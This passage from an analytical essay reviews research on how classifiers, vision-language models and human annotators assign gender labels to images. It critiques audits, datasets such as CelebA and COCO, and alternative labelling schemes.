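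Some details of the design fit less well with its aim. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the system treats the prediction as confirmed, so anyone who looks away or reads slowly keeps the machine's label. A user who types a word outside the three options, such as "agender", also gets the original prediction back. Quaresmini and Zanotti say developers could easily extend the list, but as written, the procedure leaves some users with a label they didn't choose, though it is meant to defer to them.

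They also offer a formula in which the usefulness *U* of such a system over time is proportional to *A*/*L*. *A* is the system's accuracy, which should grow as people correct it, and *L* is how incomplete its list of labels has become as new terms for gender come into use. The system therefore becomes more useful only while accuracy grows proportionally faster than incompleteness. For example, if accuracy rose from 80 to 88 percent while incompleteness grew by a fifth, usefulness would fall by about 8 percent. Nobody has measured either quantity in this way, and Quaresmini and Zanotti call for studies that would.

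The hardest question for the proposal is why a system that must ask the user anyway should predict gender from the face first. Quaresmini and Zanotti largely accept that their design is slower and less automatic, and say that fairness justifies this. But a form that simply asked for the user's gender would be equally fair and faster, and it would not begin by misgendering anyone. It would also spare trans people the work of correcting the system, a burden that the researchers acknowledge may itself be unjust. The prediction saves only one tap on a screen, and only for people whose gender the system gets right.

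The pictured person must also be present and know about the label to correct it. Correction could work in a phone app, where the user is holding the camera, but not for a billboard that classifies passers-by or for photographs already in image datasets. If an annotator has labelled the person on the railway platform "male", that person has probably never heard of the dataset and has no way to object.

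## What classifiers and annotators respond to

A dataset maker can define "male" in any of the four ways, but the labels may not follow the definition. Labels meant to record sex might follow hairstyles, and labels meant to record presentation might follow an annotator's guess about what someone really is. Experiments can investigate what leads a program or a person to label a picture "male".

Ordinary photographs can't show what classifiers and annotators respond to, so researchers have used pictures of people whose sex, gender identity and appearance don't match, or pictures that show too little to judge gender from.

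### An audit of commercial classifiers

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial services that software developers could rent, beginning with ten. Eight of them labeled each face with one of two genders. When a service also gave a confidence score, the score for the gender it chose was never below 0.5. Clarifai scored a young woman beside a statue at 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male, and a developer who used only the label would not see how close the two scores were.

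The researchers then collected 2,450 photographs from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. Each picture showed one face, at least three-quarters visible and without obvious filters. Four services classified the pictures, and the researchers counted how often the result matched the hashtag, treating #transman as male and #transwoman as female.

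| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

The other three hashtags scored 0 percent because no service had an output that could match them, so these scores don't show which features of a face the services respond to. The paper's text names Microsoft as the most accurate service for trans men, but the figures in the table show that Clarifai was. Microsoft's result for #woman is based on only 100 pictures, but leaving Microsoft out would lower the #woman average only to 97.7 percent.

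Neither a detector of sex registered at birth nor a detector of gender identity would produce this table, although The College Fix read the audit as evidence of a sex detector. If the services had detected sex registered at birth about as reliably as they classified #man and #woman, they would have labeled nearly all the trans women male and matched the hashtag perhaps 2 or 3 percent of the time. They matched it 87 percent of the time. If they had detected gender identity, they would have labeled trans men male as often as other men, but the rate for trans men was 27 percentage points lower.

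A program that responds to how a face looks could produce these figures if most of the trans women looked feminine and a smaller majority of the trans men looked masculine. That is probably what happened, but the audit didn't test it, because nobody asked outside observers how the people in the pictures looked. Such a check would have been especially fair to Clarifai, which called its output "gender appearance" and so never claimed that it would match a person's hashtag.

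Defenders of the sex view could reply that the software responds to the effects of hormones on the face. The National Academies panel treats sex as a cluster of traits that includes hormones, so on its definition such software would be responding to sex. It would classify many trans people by their gender and others by their sex at birth, depending on how long they had been taking hormones. The audit can't rule this out, but it does rule out the stronger claim that the software detects something fixed at conception.

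### How far to trust the hashtags

People choose which selfies they post, so a trans woman who tags a picture #transwoman has probably picked one in which she likes how she looks. This would make the services seem better at recognising trans people than they would be on security camera footage, for example.

Hashtags are also a rough guide to identity. Many posts carried two or more of the seven hashtags. A man who writes #man may be trans, and a person who writes #transwoman may also be non-binary, as Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge. If some of the #man pictures showed trans men, the true gap between cisgender and trans men would be slightly larger than the gap in the table.

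The stage of transition matters most. Some of the people may have taken hormones for years and others may not have started, so 70.5 percent is an average over an unknown mixture. With 350 pictures, each service's figure for trans men also has a margin of error of about five points either way. The ranking of the services is therefore less secure than the gap between trans and other users, which appears in all four.

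Some photographs contained evidence of gender identity that the classifiers did not use. One agender person wore a T-shirt that read "not cis". Three services classified this person as male, and Amazon as female. Amazon also classified a shirtless trans man with visible scars from chest surgery as female, and Microsoft did the same with a bearded trans man holding a syringe, apparently of testosterone. A viewer who knew what the scars or the syringe meant could have worked out how these men saw themselves.

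Some errors are also hard to explain by appearance alone. A separate feature of Microsoft's service that lists a picture's contents gave the label "boy" to a thin blonde trans woman in fuchsia lipstick. It gave "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man" to one picture of a woman with long hair in a low-cut red dress.

### The same people before and after surgery

Comparing photographs of the same person reduces the uncertainty about who is in them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition Neural Networks Confirm Success of Facial Feminization Surgery*, used standardised pictures of 20 trans women from before and after surgery that made their faces more feminine. Four publicly available neural networks classified the women as female 53 percent of the time before surgery and 98 percent afterwards, the same rate as for the cisgender women in the comparison group. Facial surgery changes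 neither chromosomes nor gender identity, so the change in output must come from something visible. The earlier study in Thieme and colleagues' collection found a similar shift.

A larger study, *Facial Feminization Surgery* (Choe, Bregman and colleagues, 2023), compared the results of 12 procedures or facial regions in 303 patients to identify which part of the face made most of the difference. It used four neural networks and the opinions of 917 members of the public.

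| Pictures | Networks: correct gender | Public: correct gender |
|---|---|---|
| after all procedures | 98% | 97% |
| after surgery where the forehead meets the nose | 96% | 95% |
| after surgery on other regions | 68% to 86% | similar pattern |

Before surgery, the patients were about as likely to be labelled male as female. Reshaping the brow and the top of the nose was almost enough by itself to change that, which agrees with the laser-scan experiments on the shape of male and female faces. This partly supports the sex view, since the networks and the public evidently respond to bone structure as well as to hair and make-up. But surgeons can change bone structure, and a label that changes when they reshape the forehead records the forehead's shape rather than the patient's sex.

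A person's gender expression can differ from how others perceive them. The review *Facial Feminization Surgery*, which shares its main title with the study by Choe and colleagues, describes research in which members of the public rated trans women who used hormones, make-up and hairstyles to look feminine. The raters still took them for men nearly half the time. In those cases, a label based on what observers see would accurately record how strangers perceived the women, but not the women's gender expression.

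Plastic surgeons ran both studies to assess their operations, and the patients wanted surgery, quite possibly because strangers misread their faces. The rate of about 50 percent before surgery therefore doesn't apply to trans women in general. The 87 percent in the Instagram audit comes from people selected in nearly the opposite way, since they had posted pictures of themselves in public.

### What a classifier can learn with the person hidden

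*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* examines whether a classifier can predict a gender label without seeing the person. Meister and colleagues define a "gender artifact" as any visual cue that correlates with the gender label in a dataset, that a program can learn, and that a human can interpret. They trained a standard image classifier on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, to distinguish pictures labelled female from pictures labelled male, based on the captions. Then they removed parts of the pictures and trained it again.

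Each classifier was scored by its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen picture labelled female as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen picture labelled male. A classifier that had learned nothing would score 50 percent, and a perfect one 100 percent.

| What remained of each COCO picture | AUC |
|---|---|
| everything | 93.4% |
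| the person on a black background | 92.7% |
| the background, with the person cut out along the outline | 79.6% |
| a list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| the person's silhouette, white on black | 74.8% |
| the background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| the position of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| a white rectangle showing the person's size and place | 58.0% |
| the average colour of the whole picture | 58.0% |

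A silhouette still shows hair length and the outline of clothes, so 74.8 percent is not very surprising. It is more surprising that the classifier still ordered about seven pairs in ten correctly when a rectangle hid everything about the person except size and position. The classifier that used average colour received only three numbers per picture, the amounts of red, green and blue.

The explanation lies in what people photograph. Pictures of people labelled male often show grassy sports fields, while those of people labelled female are often close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin. On average, people labelled female fill 18 percent of the picture and people labelled male fill 13 percent. The objects most useful for recognising the label "male" included skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those for "female" included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears.

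The pattern also appears in Open Images, where the labels came from MIAP's annotators. Classifiers scored 59.1 percent there using average colour and about 63 percent using the background with the person covered. When the person was covered in both datasets, a classifier trained on COCO also did better than chance on Open Images, at 60.7 percent.

### Is the prediction incoherent?

Meister and colleagues conclude from these results that what a gender classifier predicts may be "a nearly incoherent concept". Its output might amount to the gender expression of whoever is most likely to hold an umbrella or to be running, rather than the gender of the person in the picture. They add that different classifiers often contradict one another.

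The experiments support a weaker conclusion than that. The researchers trained a new classifier for each row of the table, so each figure shows how much information about the label survives in that version of the pictures, not what a classifier relies on when it can see everything. The first two rows are a better guide to that, and removing the entire background lowered performance by only 0.7 points. Meister and colleagues observed that when the person was visible, the classifier was more confident about people in settings that went against stereotype, such as a woman playing tennis. Gender labels can have correlates without being incoherent, just as occupation is a coherent category even though one can guess strangers' occupations better than chance from the cars they drive.

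An AUC of 58 percent is also only slightly better than chance. It means ordering about 58 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with about 50 by guessing.

Classifiers mostly agree with each other on ordinary pictures. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) assigned genders to web images by comparing their CLIP embeddings with those of photographs of 597 people who had reported their own gender. On 11,000 pictures with a single face, the results agreed closely with those of Amazon's classifier. In the 2019 audit, the four services nearly always agreed about #man and #woman but differed on trans people. This pattern suggests that the services weigh the same sort of evidence differently when it is mixed.

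The argument is much stronger for pictures in which the person is small, hidden or turned away. In these pictures the background may supply most of the evidence, and a reader who sees only the output can't tell whether it did. If a classifier returned "male" for the person on the railway platform, the reason might be the suit, the haircut, the person's size in the frame or the grey of the station.

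This counts against calling the output "gender expression" as much as against calling it sex or identity, since the colour of a lawn is not part of how anyone expresses gender. Meister and colleagues use "gender expression" for the labels they trained on, which is defensible because a human looked at a person and formed an impression. The output is an estimate of which label a human would have given, based on whatever evidence helped, so "predicted label" would be an accurate name for it.

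COCO's gender labels are not fully reliable, because its caption writers sometimes guessed from context or stereotype. A classifier that labels a tiny figure on a snowy slope "male" may be reproducing those guesses. The caption writers, and not only the classifier, would then have been responding to the background.

### Newer models and unclear pictures

General models that accept both images and text have largely replaced dedicated gender classifiers, and their labels depend heavily on how much the picture shows. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested CLIP on a standard set of face photographs without training it for the task. With the whole face visible, CLIP correctly labelled 95.1 percent of men and 93.1 percent of women. With only the region around the eyes visible, it correctly labelled 97.7 percent of men but 49.8 percent of women, so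 its errors were mostly women labelled as men.

The eye region contained usable evidence, since a simple classifier trained on CLIP's own scores was right about 80 percent of the time for both men and women. The male default therefore came from where CLIP's untrained decision drew the line between the two answers, and a different line removed it.

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) removed the gender cues altogether. They generated more than 800 pictures of faceless or obscured people at work in 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with a visible sign of gender. When four openly available models described the pictures, three almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, mentioned it in a minority of cases, usually describing the person as male. The researchers then told the models to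 guess male or female in one word.

| Occupation | Women among US workers | Pictures guessed male, across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| florist | 66.0% | 82% to 88% |
| nurse | 87.3% | 33% to 58% |
| hairdresser | 92.0% | 88% to 97% |
| babysitter | 93.2% | 72% to 97% |
| preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40% to 73% |

The models consistently labeled only make-up artists female. If they had been relying on occupational stereotypes, they would have labeled hairdressers and babysitters female too. When the researchers prompted one model to list its evidence before guessing, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the job is not gender-specific, and it guessed male.

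Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured which gendered words were closest to the models' internal representations of each picture. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the representations were closer to female words even though the models answered "male". Male associations strengthened through the network's layers, while female ones peaked partway and then weakened. Changing a worker's clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the male association. The internal measure is rough, since it correlated only moderately (0.52) with a second method, but the models' answers don't depend on it.

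The image generator may have drawn faceless workers with male builds by default, and a single annotator may have missed this. Some of the "male" guesses would then be responses to body shape. The four models are also small by current standards. Still, a label of "male" on a figure with no discernible gender can't record sex, gender identity or gender expression, because a generated figure has no sex or gender identity and these figures showed no sign of gender expression.

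The wording of a request often determines whether a model guesses. Girrbach and colleagues let their models answer "unclear". *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tells models to report "what you actually see" but offers only "male" and "female" as answers. It uses this prompt on Meta's first Casual Conversations dataset, whose participants could describe themselves as "other".

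Whether a model labels a picture at all can also depend on who is asking. *Refusal as silence* (2026) had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, classify people in the same pictures as male or female, but varied whether the user claimed to be male, female, non-binary or transgender. The model's refusal rate changed with the user's stated gender. A dataset built from such answers will have gaps that depend on the prompt and not on the people pictured.

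Offering a "nonbinary" option changes little by itself. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), a vision-language model with that option labelled 5,675,715 boxes around people in generated images and chose "nonbinary" 332 times, or about once in 17,000. *FACET*'s human annotators, working on photographs, chose it more often, though still for fewer than one person in 200. Researchers on the 2025 paper also looked at a sample of the images in which the model had found no clear gender. They saw people in shadow, far away or out of focus, along with infants and isolated body parts, so "unclear" mostly meant that the picture showed too little to judge gender.

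Most tests of newer models compare men with women or use invented people. For evidence about people whose sex and gender differ, researchers still go back to the 2019 audit, as Quaresmini and Zanotti did in 2025.

### How well annotators agree, and about what

Human annotators agree about people's gender more than about most other attributes they label. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), three workers judged the gender of each person in a set of web images and could answer "unsure". All three gave the same answer for 92.5 percent of people, and at least two did for 99.6 percent. The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected from random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Gender scored 0.89, while age and ethnicity reached only moderate agreement.

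Agreement among annotators makes a label correct under only one of the four meanings, the one where the label records how a person looks to observers. If the label records sex or identity, agreement shows only that the annotators make the same guess. For example, three strangers who look at a trans man early in his transition may all answer "woman", which would raise kappa even though the label is wrong about his identity.

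Agreement may also be high because the annotators have similar backgrounds. The researchers suspect this explains the higher than expected agreement on ethnicity, and it could apply to gender too. Workers who grew up with the same ideas about hair and clothes will agree about a woman in a suit, and a group from elsewhere might agree just as firmly on the opposite answer.

*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) concludes that annotators who see both a person's pictures and text rely mainly on the pictures when judging gender. Five crowdworkers judged each social media account from its pictures, its text or both. Workers who saw both agreed with one another to almost the same degree as those who saw only pictures. But the test compared levels of agreement rather than the labels themselves, so the two groups could have agreed equally well on different labels. If the conclusion is right,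 annotators may not record a person's stated gender even when they see the profile that states it.

*Beyond She and He*, a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, describes an experiment in which text about a person's job and behaviour became crucial to how cisgender participants judged gender when the face was ambiguous. Participants rated around 10 percent of the people as non-binary, at least twenty times the rate in *FACET* or in the labels that models produce. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of faces.

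### Who is looking

Face perception researchers have long reported a "male bias", in which people mistake women's faces for men's more often than the reverse. This bias resembles CLIP's behaviour with the eye region and Kessler and McKenna's finding that people see a figure as female only when they can't see it as male.

The observer's own sex seems to have little effect on how they rate faces. In *Male or Female?*, men and women rated 20 faces, and blends of them that ranged between male and female, and their ratings did not differ significantly. Earlier studies had found that women judge female faces better than men do, and the paper attributes the discrepancy to differences in method.

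Whether an annotator is trans or non-binary may matter more. Another experiment in *Beyond She and He* asked people to assign pronouns, professions and personalities to a male, a female and an androgynous face. Cisgender participants gave more stereotyped answers and used gender-neutral pronouns less often than trans and non-binary participants. People who were more open to non-binary gender used these pronouns more. Three faces are too few to show how often annotators would disagree over a large dataset, but the result suggests that they would disagree most about people who look androgynous. These experiments didn't compare observers from different countries, so they can't show whether people in different countries would agree on who looks "feminine".

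A classifier can match human labels on ordinary faces and differ from them on unusual ones. *Varying sex and identity of faces affects face categorization differently* compared people's answers with those of several neural networks on faces altered to look like the other sex. With unfamiliar faces, people showed the usual male bias, but one network did not. Two others, including the design that Meister and colleagues used, classified the original faces almost perfectly but had trouble with the altered ones, and their errors were in the opposite direction to people's. "Perceived gender" is therefore a doubtful name for a classifier's output unless someone has checked it against people's judgements of the same kind of faces.

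### Asking the people who are looked at

Few studies ask the pictured people how their appearance relates to their identity. Beretta, Voto and Rozera (2024), in *Decoding faces*, approached this with an online survey. Participants stated their gender identity, whether their expression followed social norms, and whether they tried to express their gender through their face. They then submitted a picture to a gender classifier that the researchers had trained on 2,000 celebrity photographs, and reported whether it guessed correctly and how uncomfortable the experience was.

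Non-binary participants tended to say that their biological sex does not influence their gender identity. Participants who thought it did also tended to say that their gender expression followed social norms. This is some evidence that identity and appearance differ more in some groups than in others, as the audit's results also imply. Participants who saw their gender as fluid were more likely to report being misgendered.

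The survey is too preliminary to support more than that. The paper gives no sample size. It reports in one place that people who put less effort into expressing their gender facially felt more discomfort when the machine misgendered them, and concludes the opposite in another. Participants who agreed that a machine's mistake is worse than a human's also tended to agree that it is better. The researchers call this consistency, but it looks more like people agreeing with whatever statement they read.

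The paper's subtitle refers to misalignments of gender identification, but no annotators rated the participants' faces, so the survey can't show how often an observer's reading differs from the person's own account. To measure that, researchers would need observers' readings and people's own accounts, including how they meant to look, for the same photographs. The self-reported identities in Meta's and Sony's datasets would supply the second half of the comparison, if their licences allowed it.

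## Whether a new name or more categories answers the objections

Many dataset makers now accept that a photograph doesn't show a person's sex or gender identity. Most of them have renamed the label, and some have also added categories beyond "male" and "female". Critics say renaming the label doesn't change the practice, since annotators still look at a stranger and choose one of two categories.

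### Old labels under a new heading

The charge is often fair. Zhao and colleagues describe their labels for people in COCO as "gender expression", but their instructions told workers to enter the "gender" of the person in the blue box. The researchers also hid five test pictures in each batch of 50 and accepted work only from people who labelled those correctly. This is a sensible way to catch careless workers, and it probably did little harm, because five people had agreed on every test picture in advance. But using it means assuming that gender has a right answer. If a label records only how someone looks to an observer, an observer who honestly sees the person differently hasn't made a mistake.

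The new name fits labels taken from captions less well. Meister and colleagues say that by gender they mean perceived gender expression, yet their COCO labels come from captions whose writers were only describing a scene and were never asked how anyone expressed gender. For Open Images, Meister and colleagues used MIAP's labels but changed "predominantly feminine" and "predominantly masculine" back to "female" and "male". They dropped MIAP's careful wording even though they shared its makers' concerns.

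Researchers still take gender labels from captions. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) searches two captions of each picture for gendered words and keeps the picture if both captions point to the same gender. Its masculine list includes "waiter", "policeman" and "chairman" as well as "man" and "he". Someone may write "policeman" because of the uniform, and a second caption that repeats the word is little further evidence of the person's gender, since its writer saw the same uniform.

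Girrbach and colleagues say at length that their labels for web images do not record sex or gender identity, and they call the labels "perceived". But the descriptions that a model wrote for the same people include unqualified sentences such as "The highlighted individual is a woman". Anyone who trains a new model on those descriptions will pass on the claim without the disclaimer.

Older databases usually had no disclaimer. Of the 92 face databases that Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed, 25 gave only overall figures for race or gender, and 34 gave no information on either. The rest labelled every picture by gender, usually without explaining how. Database makers in general did describe lighting and camera angles in detail. One database of public figures had the labels "male" and "attractive woman", but no label simply for women. Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that the databases use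 visible gender expression as a proxy for identity.

Nobody can safely rename old labels in bulk, as the two databases that cited a source for their gender categories illustrate. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains pictures of members of parliament, based its labels on each politician's name, appearance and titles such as "Mr" or "Ms". IBM's Diversity in Faces gave each picture a program's estimate of gender, scored from 0 to 1, and labels from crowdworkers. Calling the parliamentary labels "perceived gender" would misdescribe them, since a politician's title may well reflect the politician's own account of their gender.

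### CelebA's "Male"

CelebA, released in 2015, is the most widely used dataset for research on facial attributes. It contains 202,599 pictures of about 10,000 celebrities, and each picture has 40 true-or-false labels such as "Wearing Lipstick", "Young" and "Male". There is no "Female" label, so researchers treat everyone who isn't "Male" as female. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that the makers say only that "a professional labeling company" produced the labels.

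In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (May 2026), Park and He reinterpreted the label "Male". They use "male" and "female" as shorthand for how outsiders classified people from their appearance, not for sex or gender identity. This suits their question of whether the label "Attractive" goes with different features in faces that look male and faces that look female. They acknowledge that CelebA's documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels, how the annotators settled ambiguous cases or how consistent they were.

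Park and He's reading is therefore an inference, made eleven years later, about what a company's staff did. A finding from the 2022 study by Wu, Bezold and colleagues supports it. They found 5,068 pairs of duplicate pictures, each pair under one celebrity's name. In 12 pairs, one copy had the label "Male" and the other didn't. If the company had looked up each celebrity's gender once and copied it to all of that person's pictures, no pair would have differed, so the staff probably judged the pictures one at a time. However, they may have recognised some of the celebrities and relied on what they knew as well as what they saw.

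The new reading also changes what counts as an error. When two annotators checked a sample of CelebA, they rejected 4.2 percent of the "Male" labels but only about 0.2 percent of the labels marking someone as not male. The 2022 study counts these disagreements as mistakes. If the label records perceived gender, they show only that some people looked male to the company's staff but not to the two annotators, who saw just the cropped face.

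### Expression and how others read it

Researchers often use "gender expression" and "perceived gender presentation" as synonyms, but only the second describes what annotators can supply. Expression is something a person does, and *Much Ado About Gender* includes in it how the person wants the world to see them. An annotator knows no more about that wish than about the person's identity. Changing a dataset's heading from "gender identity" to "gender expression" therefore replaces one claim about the person that annotators can't verify from the picture with another.

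Strangers can misread expression, as raters did with many of the trans women in the research on facial surgery. A person can also give an impression of gender without expressing any. A patient did not choose the hospital gown, and a small child did not choose the haircut, but observers may still take each of them for male or female. "Perceived gender presentation" describes that accurately, while "gender expression" would treat a parent's choice as the child's.

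*Investigating students' gender expression and its relation to sense of belonging* (2026) reports interviews with physics students about why their ratings of their own gender expression differed from how they thought others saw them. The students based their ratings on personality and behaviour as well as appearance, and often associated masculinity with logic and with showing less emotion. A photograph shows little of a person's personality or behaviour, so even an annotator with excellent judgement would be rating something narrower than what the students meant by expression.

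### What a change of name can do

*Nonbinary Systems* (2020), which discusses gender equity in planetary science, grants that researchers write disclaimers with good intentions but calls them "empty gestures". Meister and colleagues come close to agreeing when they concede that calling their program a "gender artifact model" does not change the fact that it is a gender classifier. They defend the name as a way to signal that they use the program only to study datasets, not to find out anyone's gender.

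A change of name is more useful if it limits what people may conclude from the labels. Suppose annotators assign 3,000 of the 10,000 people in a dataset to one group. If the group is called "female" under the heading "sex", a reader may reasonably compare the 30 percent with a census. If the label is "looked feminine to most annotators", the reader would first need to show that looks are a good guide to sex in these pictures. If a model fails more often on this group, the result shows that it does worse on people who look feminine, but not how well it works for trans women, some of whom annotators will have put in the other group.

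Renaming the label may help the person in the picture less, because a label that describes only appearance is harder to contest. A woman can call the label "male" beside her photograph false, but she has to accept that "looked masculine to three annotators" may be true, even if she dislikes it just as much.

A new name can't stop other people from reusing the labels. A training program uses the label values without the text that explains them. *MAAD-Face* (2020) transferred attribute labels, including "Male", from existing datasets to more than three million other pictures. Leaving gender out of a dataset doesn't stop others from adding it. Scheuerman and colleagues report that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known face database, had no gender labels until outside researchers added them.

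Besides choosing a name, Girrbach and colleagues consider giving out their gender and race labels only on request, require users to acknowledge the ethical limits, and rule out surveillance, predictive policing, biometric identification and commercial profiling. These conditions give them grounds to refuse a request, but they still have to trust people who already have the file. They also warn that labelling at this scale could make passing human biases look like objective truth, and better wording would not remove that danger.

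### Why so many datasets stop at two

Renaming the label does not address the second objection, that there are only two categories. *Gender in Pixels* (Beretta, 2024) reviewed 65 computer vision papers that at least acknowledged other genders, and many of these still left non-binary people out. In 12 papers, the task made including them impractical, typically because the model or dataset studied had only two categories. Seven cited a lack of data, three cited numbers too small for reliable statistics, and six gave no reason.

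These reasons reinforce one another, because each two-category dataset makes the next study's omission of other categories look unavoidable. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) justifies its own two categories by saying that image generators learned mostly from two genders. *The Nonbinary Fraction* (2019), a critique of research on gender in astronomy, objects that such reasoning makes who counts depend on statistical significance. Five people are too few for a reliable error rate, but a researcher can still report that there were five.

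### Alternatives to two boxes

The simplest alternative is MIAP's "unknown", which keeps many guesses out of a dataset but doesn't distinguish people who are hard to see from people who are hard to classify. Wu, Bezold and colleagues had a similar problem with CelebA's label for an open mouth, because some people were holding a microphone in front of their mouths, so they added the value "information not visible". A gender label could likewise separate "too little to see" from "clear, but neither" with only one more button.

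How researchers use the extra group also matters. *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender* (2021), about devices that estimate body fat and ask for the user's sex, argues that a third option is appropriate only if the underlying calculation changes too. It cites Facebook, which let people choose from many genders while its advertising system still sorted them into male and female. If researchers add an "unknown" label and then discard everyone given it, their results will cover the same two groups.

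A "non-binary" class looks more inclusive, and Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) built one in *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* from about 2,000 pictures of 67 public figures on a Wikipedia list of people with non-binary identities. A classifier with only two outputs mislabelled 609 of 1,260 test pictures, including 510 of non-binary people that it could not have labelled correctly. After further training with a third output, the best program labelled 92 percent of the non-binary pictures correctly.

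This result doesn't show that non-binary people look alike. The researchers report how they split the pictures between training and testing, but not whether they kept each person's pictures together. With about 30 pictures per person, the same faces could easily have appeared in both sets, and the program could have scored well by recognising individuals. The three people pictured as examples in the paper are also drag performers, who are hardly typical of non-binary people. The researchers write that gender identity isn't necessarily tied to physical appearance, which is a reason to doubt that a face classifier should have a non-binary category at all.

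Critics argue that non-binary people have no common look to detect, since a non-binary person may have a beard, a floral dress, both or neither. Girrbach and colleagues left out a non-binary class for similar reasons, as MIAP's makers had, but admit that this adds to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets.

The evidence on how people imagine a non-binary appearance fits the criticism. Wan and colleagues asked Americans how likely someone would be to use a given phrase, such as one about a jawline, to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Phrases linked most strongly to non-binary people were the rarest, and raters agreed least about them. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) found that image generators depict some non-cisgender identities as less human, more stereotyped and more sexualised. A classifier with a "non-binary" output may learn a similar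 caricature. Beretta adds that a security system could treat people who don't fit gender norms as suspicious, which a separate label would make easier.

The class makes much better sense when people label themselves, though offering it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) audited CV, a collection of voice recordings whose speakers could choose "male/masculine", "female/feminine", "non-binary" or "transgender". It found no recordings from speakers who had chosen either of the last two. Speakers could pick only one answer, so a trans man had to decide whether to record that he was a man or that he was trans.

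George and Surdeanu (2023), in *It's not Sexually Suggestive; It's Educative*, avoid naming an identity. They sorted 1,000 TikTok videos into five kinds of gender expression:

| Label | Meaning | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | predominantly feminine | 364 |
| Masculine | predominantly masculine | 338 |
| Non-conforming | departs from traditional norms | 18 |
| Diverse | several people whose expression differs | 122 |
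| None | no people, or little more than hands | 158 |

This scheme has separate labels for a clearly visible person who fits neither of the usual descriptions and a video with nobody to describe, whereas "unknown" would cover both. But an annotator can apply "non-conforming" only by first guessing the person's gender, or by keeping the label for people who visibly mix masculine and feminine styles. Quaresmini and Zanotti call someone's expression conforming if it meets society's expectations, and those expectations depend on whether society takes the person for a man or a woman. The dark suit on the railway platform conforms if a man is wearing it and perhaps doesn't if a woman is.

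There is also little evidence about how reliably people can apply the non-conforming label. The second author relabelled a tenth of the videos and agreed closely with the first set of labels, but a sample of 100 would contain only about two of the 18 non-conforming videos. Eighteen videos are also too few to test models for bias involving this group, and testing for bias is the only use George and Surdeanu intended for the labels.

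A scale, such as IBM's 0-to-1 score, avoids the boundary between categories. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that masculine and feminine characteristics lie on a spectrum, although their dataset gives each person one dominant label. However, on a single scale, rating someone as more feminine also means rating them as less masculine. Someone with a full beard and heavy make-up would score near the middle, as would someone with few gendered features.

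Separate scales for masculine and feminine distinguish those two people, and the results of Wan and colleagues suggest that this can matter. Across their 316 phrases, ratings for men and women were only weakly opposed, with a correlation of −0.16, where −1 would mean that one rating always falls in proportion as the other rises. The correlation was −0.61 among phrases written by study participants, but 0.27 among phrases from novels. These are ratings of words, not pictures, so they show only that people don't always treat "like a man" as the reverse of "like a woman". Two scales take longer to fill in, and most comparisons between groups will still need a cut-off, which brings back a boundary between categories.

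Dataset makers can also drop gender and label visible features, such as make-up, facial hair or clothes. The 2023 audit of text-to-image models does this when it compares how often generators put certain clothes on "a man" and "a woman". These labels imply very little about the person, and they can show which feature a model responds to. Evidence from CelebA suggests they are often less reliable than the gender label they would replace. In a test on 1,000 pictures, two annotators disagreed about "Male" 23 times, "Wearing Lipstick" 133 times and "Heavy Makeup" 181 times. Checkers rejected 39 percent of the labels marking someone as bearded, perhaps because annotators differ on how much stubble counts as a beard.

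Feature labels still carry information about gender. Park and He found a correlation of −0.79 between CelebA's "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male" labels, so the first predicts the second fairly well. A list of features also doesn't record the overall impression a person makes, which is what employers and other strangers react to.

### Ten votes on one picture

The same opinions can produce different labels under different labelling schemes. In a hypothetical example, ten annotators look at a clear picture of someone with cropped hair, a suit jacket, eyeliner and large earrings. Each rates how masculine and how feminine the person looks, from 0 to 4. If they had to choose one word, they would choose the side they rated higher. If they could answer "unknown", they would do so whenever their two ratings were one point apart.

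| Annotators | Masculine rating | Feminine rating | Two categories | Two categories and "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | masculine | masculine |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | masculine | unknown |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | feminine | unknown |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | feminine | feminine |
| **Published label** | **2.6 on average** | **2.4 on average** | **masculine, 6 votes to 4** | **unknown, 6 votes of 10** |

With two categories, the dataset records the person as masculine, and its users don't learn that four annotators disagreed. Adding "unknown" groups the picture with pictures that show too little of the person, although every annotator saw this person clearly. The two scales come closest to what the annotators thought, which is that the person looks both quite masculine and quite feminine.

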